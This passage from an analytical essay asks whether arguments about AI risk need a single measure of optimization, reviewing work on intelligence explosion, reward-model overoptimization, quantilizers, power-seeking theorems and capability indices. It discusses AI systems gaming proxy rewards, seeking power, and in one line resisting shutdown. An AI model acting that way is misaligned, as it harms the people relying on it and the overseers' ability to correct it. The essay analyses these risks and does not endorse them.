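Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number can be large compared with the score of a simple system. The Legg-Hutter measure is much more sensitive, since a change of machine can put a useless agent near the top. If computing time doesn't count, a short program can find the best chess moves by trying everything, so playing chess well adds almost nothing to g. Kosoy therefore has another version that also penalizes the use of time and memory, which means that someone has to choose how heavily to penalize each. Kosoy hoped to prove that a high enough score also determines the goal, at least for practical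 purposes, but came to think that the first formal statement of this was false.

Wentworth tries to use resources as the missing standard. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, another to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They end up with the same pizza and three dollars less. If they prefer more money to less, no utility function over toppings can explain these trades. Using money as a measuring stick therefore rules out some goals that behaviour alone would allow.

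The coin machine, for example, turns over 1.5 coins per row on average. A machine whose only goal was to make the coins match could turn over just the coins showing the less common face, which takes 1.25 turns on average. If turns use up resources, our machine is either wasteful or has the specific goal of matching the leftmost coin. We couldn't infer this from the finished rows alone.

But we had to assume that turns use up resources. Wentworth's open problem is to find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, without assuming anything about agents. He expects energy and money to be good candidates because they help with so many goals, but admits this is an intuition. The person with the pizza could also have a utility function over their history of swaps, so someone still has to choose what the utility function is defined over. A commenter points out that fuel is useful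 only to whoever controls it. More fuel for your enemy is bad for you, so we have to draw a boundary around you before we can identify your resources.

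## Whether arguments about AI risk can rest on one measure of optimization

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI treat optimization as a single quantity, like weight, that a system can have more or less of. Some of these arguments require a numerical scale with a fixed zero or meaningful distances between values. Others require only a ranking, or only the claim that one state ranks above all others.

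### An explosion of intelligence

In June 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself could improve far faster than anything in history. His essay, which appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), describes the past as "optimization power in, and optimized products out". Natural selection produced more and more complex organisms, but those organisms hardly ever improved natural selection itself, with sex a rare exception. Similarly, people invented science without redesigning the brain. A self-improving AI would use its products to increase its own optimization power.

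Estimating how fast a feedback loop of AI self-improvement would run requires a unit of ability, even though arguing that the loop exists does not. One objection to rapid self-improvement is that each equal step in ability might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection applied roughly constant optimization power to humans' ancestors and didn't take exponentially longer for each step. Checking his answer would require knowing which steps between an ape's mind and a human's are equal.

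Hanson replied in the same book with a different measure, based on population and resource use. By that measure, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar factor. Hanson thinks Yudkowsky's theory implies that the speedup from the arrival of humans should have been much larger. But Yudkowsky was measuring how improbable the products were, so faster population growth isn't a direct test of his theory.

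In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book *Superintelligence*, defines the book's "optimization power" as the effort going into making the system smarter, and "recalcitrance" as how hard it is to make progress with that effort. This sense of optimization power is different from Yudkowsky's measure of improbability.

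Suppose recalcitrance is constant and the AI supplies all the effort. Its intelligence I then grows exponentially if effort is proportional to I, and becomes infinite in a finite time if effort is proportional to I². But the first curve becomes a straight line if we measure intelligence by log I, and the second does if we measure it by −1/I. We therefore can't use the equation to distinguish an explosion from steady progress until something fixes the scale.

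MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom's equations were "intended for illustration only" and that he called treating intelligence as one-dimensional a simplification. This seems fair, since what matters is when an AI could do particular things, such as run a laboratory, and those dates don't depend on a scale of intelligence. But an equation meant only for illustration can't support a prediction of fast growth. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* argues that Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance are either one-off or apply to any software, so his case has to rest on a huge increase in effort. We can at least measure effort, in hours of research or computing.

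### Optimizing a proxy too hard

Another worry is that a system will do damage by optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure of what people want. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. A large "gold" model took the place of human judges, and smaller proxy models learned to predict its preferences, typically from 90,000 comparisons between answers. As the researchers optimized answers for a proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

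They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one. One method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An answer in the top fraction t of the ranking then becomes n(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A single draw has a KL divergence of zero, but its optimization power averages 1.44 bits by chance alone. The best of 1,000 draws has a KL divergence of 8.5 bits and an average optimization power of 10.8 bits.

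If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, which trains the model by trial and error

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1/4, best-of-n sampling does best at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 148 answers. By 16 nats, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

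Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to reduce it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A model that learned to open every answer with the same greeting would have a higher KL divergence but might be no better or worse, while a small, targeted change could alter its behaviour a lot. When Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike.

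Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true score is at most

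σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence allowed in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 4.7σ to 5.2σ, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. The experiments fitted the predicted pattern closely, for both best-of-n sampling and a second method. KL divergence is therefore useful for setting a limit within one kind of training, though it isn't a universal measure.

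### Values that are almost right

Cross and colleagues call an agent's value function catastrophic if increasing optimizing power, k, without limit drives expected human value to its lowest possible level for every type of optimizer.

The simplest model has finitely many states with values from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the agent's values match human values in all but a fraction β of states. If humans don't rate any state 1, a catastrophic value function can meet this condition whenever β is large enough to allow a mismatch in one state.

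Suppose the agent at the railway junction values three of the four states as humans do but gives the crash a value of 1 instead of 0. With the Boltzmann formula and equally likely starting states, expected human value falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and almost zero at k = 100. With the correct values, it would have risen to 0.90. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, so even an agent guaranteed to agree with humans on 99.9999% of them could still make a catastrophic mistake.

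If humans rate m states as perfect and use at least three different values in all, the agent must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. Values can't exceed 1, so a bad state can be the agent's sole favourite only if the agent also undervalues every perfect state. Without this cap, the agent could value a crash at 2, and one mistake would again be enough.

When states vary continuously, no guarantee of this kind is strict enough, because a value function can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state. Valuing all the right things isn't enough either. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant may value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but if it trades them off differently from the owners, it may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

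These results don't require a scale for optimizing power, because only the agent's top-ranked states matter in the limit. For the same reason, we can't use them to determine how much power is dangerous. Cross and colleagues also point out that they prove only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that probability would require assumptions about which functions training favours. If it favours simple ones, the estimate depends on the reference machine, as universal intelligence does.

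### When a ranking is enough

Cross and colleagues built partly on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy ignores some of the features people value. Because resources are limited, maximizing the proxy drives every ignored feature to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that true utility must eventually fall if a condition called compactness holds.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, where neither can be negative and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. True utility falls if x and y both started at 3, but rises if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee harm. It is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower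 limit, although proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions, which need less information about value:

| Condition | What it requires | What we need to know about value |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | For any level of utility, the affordable states at or above it form a closed and bounded set | Utilities, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant |
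| Minimal Balance | Every best state has some ignored feature above its minimum | Which states are best |
| Actual Balance | Some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and any possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present | A ranking of states, which may be incomplete |

Maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually makes things worse than they are now if Actual Balance holds. The case against maximizing a proxy therefore doesn't need a utility function, although Neth's results concern only the long run and don't give a safe stopping point.

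Neth suggests stopping when true value starts to fall. This requires knowing only whether the value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. An AI might also resist being switched off.

### Quantilizers

Another option is to limit optimization in advance. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by its value function, then picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. It weights the actions in that fraction by a baseline distribution, such as how often people would take each one.

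No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. Suppose human signal operators cause a crash once in a million decisions, and the agent mistakenly ranks crashing first. With q = 1%, it causes a crash once in 10,000 decisions, while an agent that always took its top-ranked action would cause one every time. If the baseline instead makes all four settings of the junction equally likely and q is 1/2, the agent crashes the trains half the time. Even with human operators as the baseline and q = 1%, the agent would cause one crash on average over 10,000 decisions.

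Every action a quantilizer takes scores at least log₂(1/q) bits of optimization power, and the quantilizer's KL divergence from the baseline is also log₂(1/q) bits. But limiting KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection than quantilizing does. With q = 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit, and a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline has at most a two-in-a-million chance under the quantilizer. Other distributions with the same divergence can raise that chance to nearly 7%. Best-of-n sampling is safer than a limit on KL divergence alone, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the baseline.

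### Seeking power

Many arguments about AI risk assume that agents with very different goals will seek power, because power is useful for almost anything. Turner and colleagues' theorems support part of this by showing that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems establish much less than the argument for AI catastrophe requires. Money helps with most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad adds that the theorems don't account for designers, who will not choose rewards at random.

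Thorstad also questions the way states are counted. In Turner and colleagues' examples, being shut down is a single state, so most reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and never leaving. Either a sensible agent would see that these states are nearly the same, and so counting them is a poor guide to its behaviour, or Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. The problem is one of coarse-graining, because the result depends on whether similar outcomes, such as ten ways of hitting a wall, are counted separately or as one.

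Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a definition of power that can avoid counting. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other does, and others too. An agent that stays on can usually choose to do nothing, which should lead to the same results as being shut down, so staying on gives it at least as much power. Tarsney proves that an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to choose the more powerful position.

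Most real choices open some options and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict these choices without more information about the agent's goals. His proof uses two positions, shown here for four outcomes:

- Veto: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
- Boost: the agent gives one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

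An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost, so it prefers the veto. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost, so it prefers the boost, even though empowerment is higher for the veto (0.42 bits) than for the boost (0.21 bits).

The ranking is clearest at the extreme, because no agent can do better than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the argument has more predictive force if some AI could realistically take control of almost everything than if even the strongest AI would be one of many powerful actors and would risk a lot by seeking more power. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

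### One scale for AI capabilities

In practice, people want a single scale to track AI progress. Ho and colleagues proposed one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which the research organization Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who took different tests. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale, even if no model has taken every test. In its usual form,

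expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model level with the benchmark scores 50%, and a model one unit above it scores 73%.

On Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, the best models gain about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The index's formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a. But we could instead measure capability as c = e^C and difficulty as b = e^D. When a is 1, the formula becomes c/(c + b), which gives the same scores. On this new scale, the best models' capability grows by 82% a year, so the gains get larger every year. The test results fit both scales equally well, so we can't use them to decide which scale is right.

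The choice of measure affects claims that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of this length because progress is then roughly a straight line. A horizon that doubles every six months shows no acceleration on that scale, but a great deal when measured in hours. Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, but the size of the change depends on the scale.

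Some conclusions depend only on how models rank. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the computing power, that reduction is the same on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Epoch AI uses such comparisons to study improvements in software. However, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization, Anthropic's internal version of the index isn't directly comparable with the public one because Anthropic's tests overlap too little with public tests.

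### Perplexity as a limit

A single scale could also support an agreement to limit AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed limits that use perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called a week later for agreed limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up.

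Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, in bits, of each word or part of a word that actually comes next. A model that gives every correct continuation a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because laboratories can all calculate it on the same text without agreeing on tasks, time limits or graders.

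A limit on AI models requires only a ranking of them, since each model is either past the limit or not. But the ranking has to match how dangerous the models are, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

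If AI limits were based on perplexity, companies would have a reason to add abilities that perplexity doesn't detect, which would make it a worse guide to danger. This would be an example of Goodhart's law. Neth thinks using several proxies helps, though all of them could still miss something important. For AI limits, this could mean testing what models can do as well as how well they predict text. The companies would then have to agree on what to do when a model passes one limit but not another.
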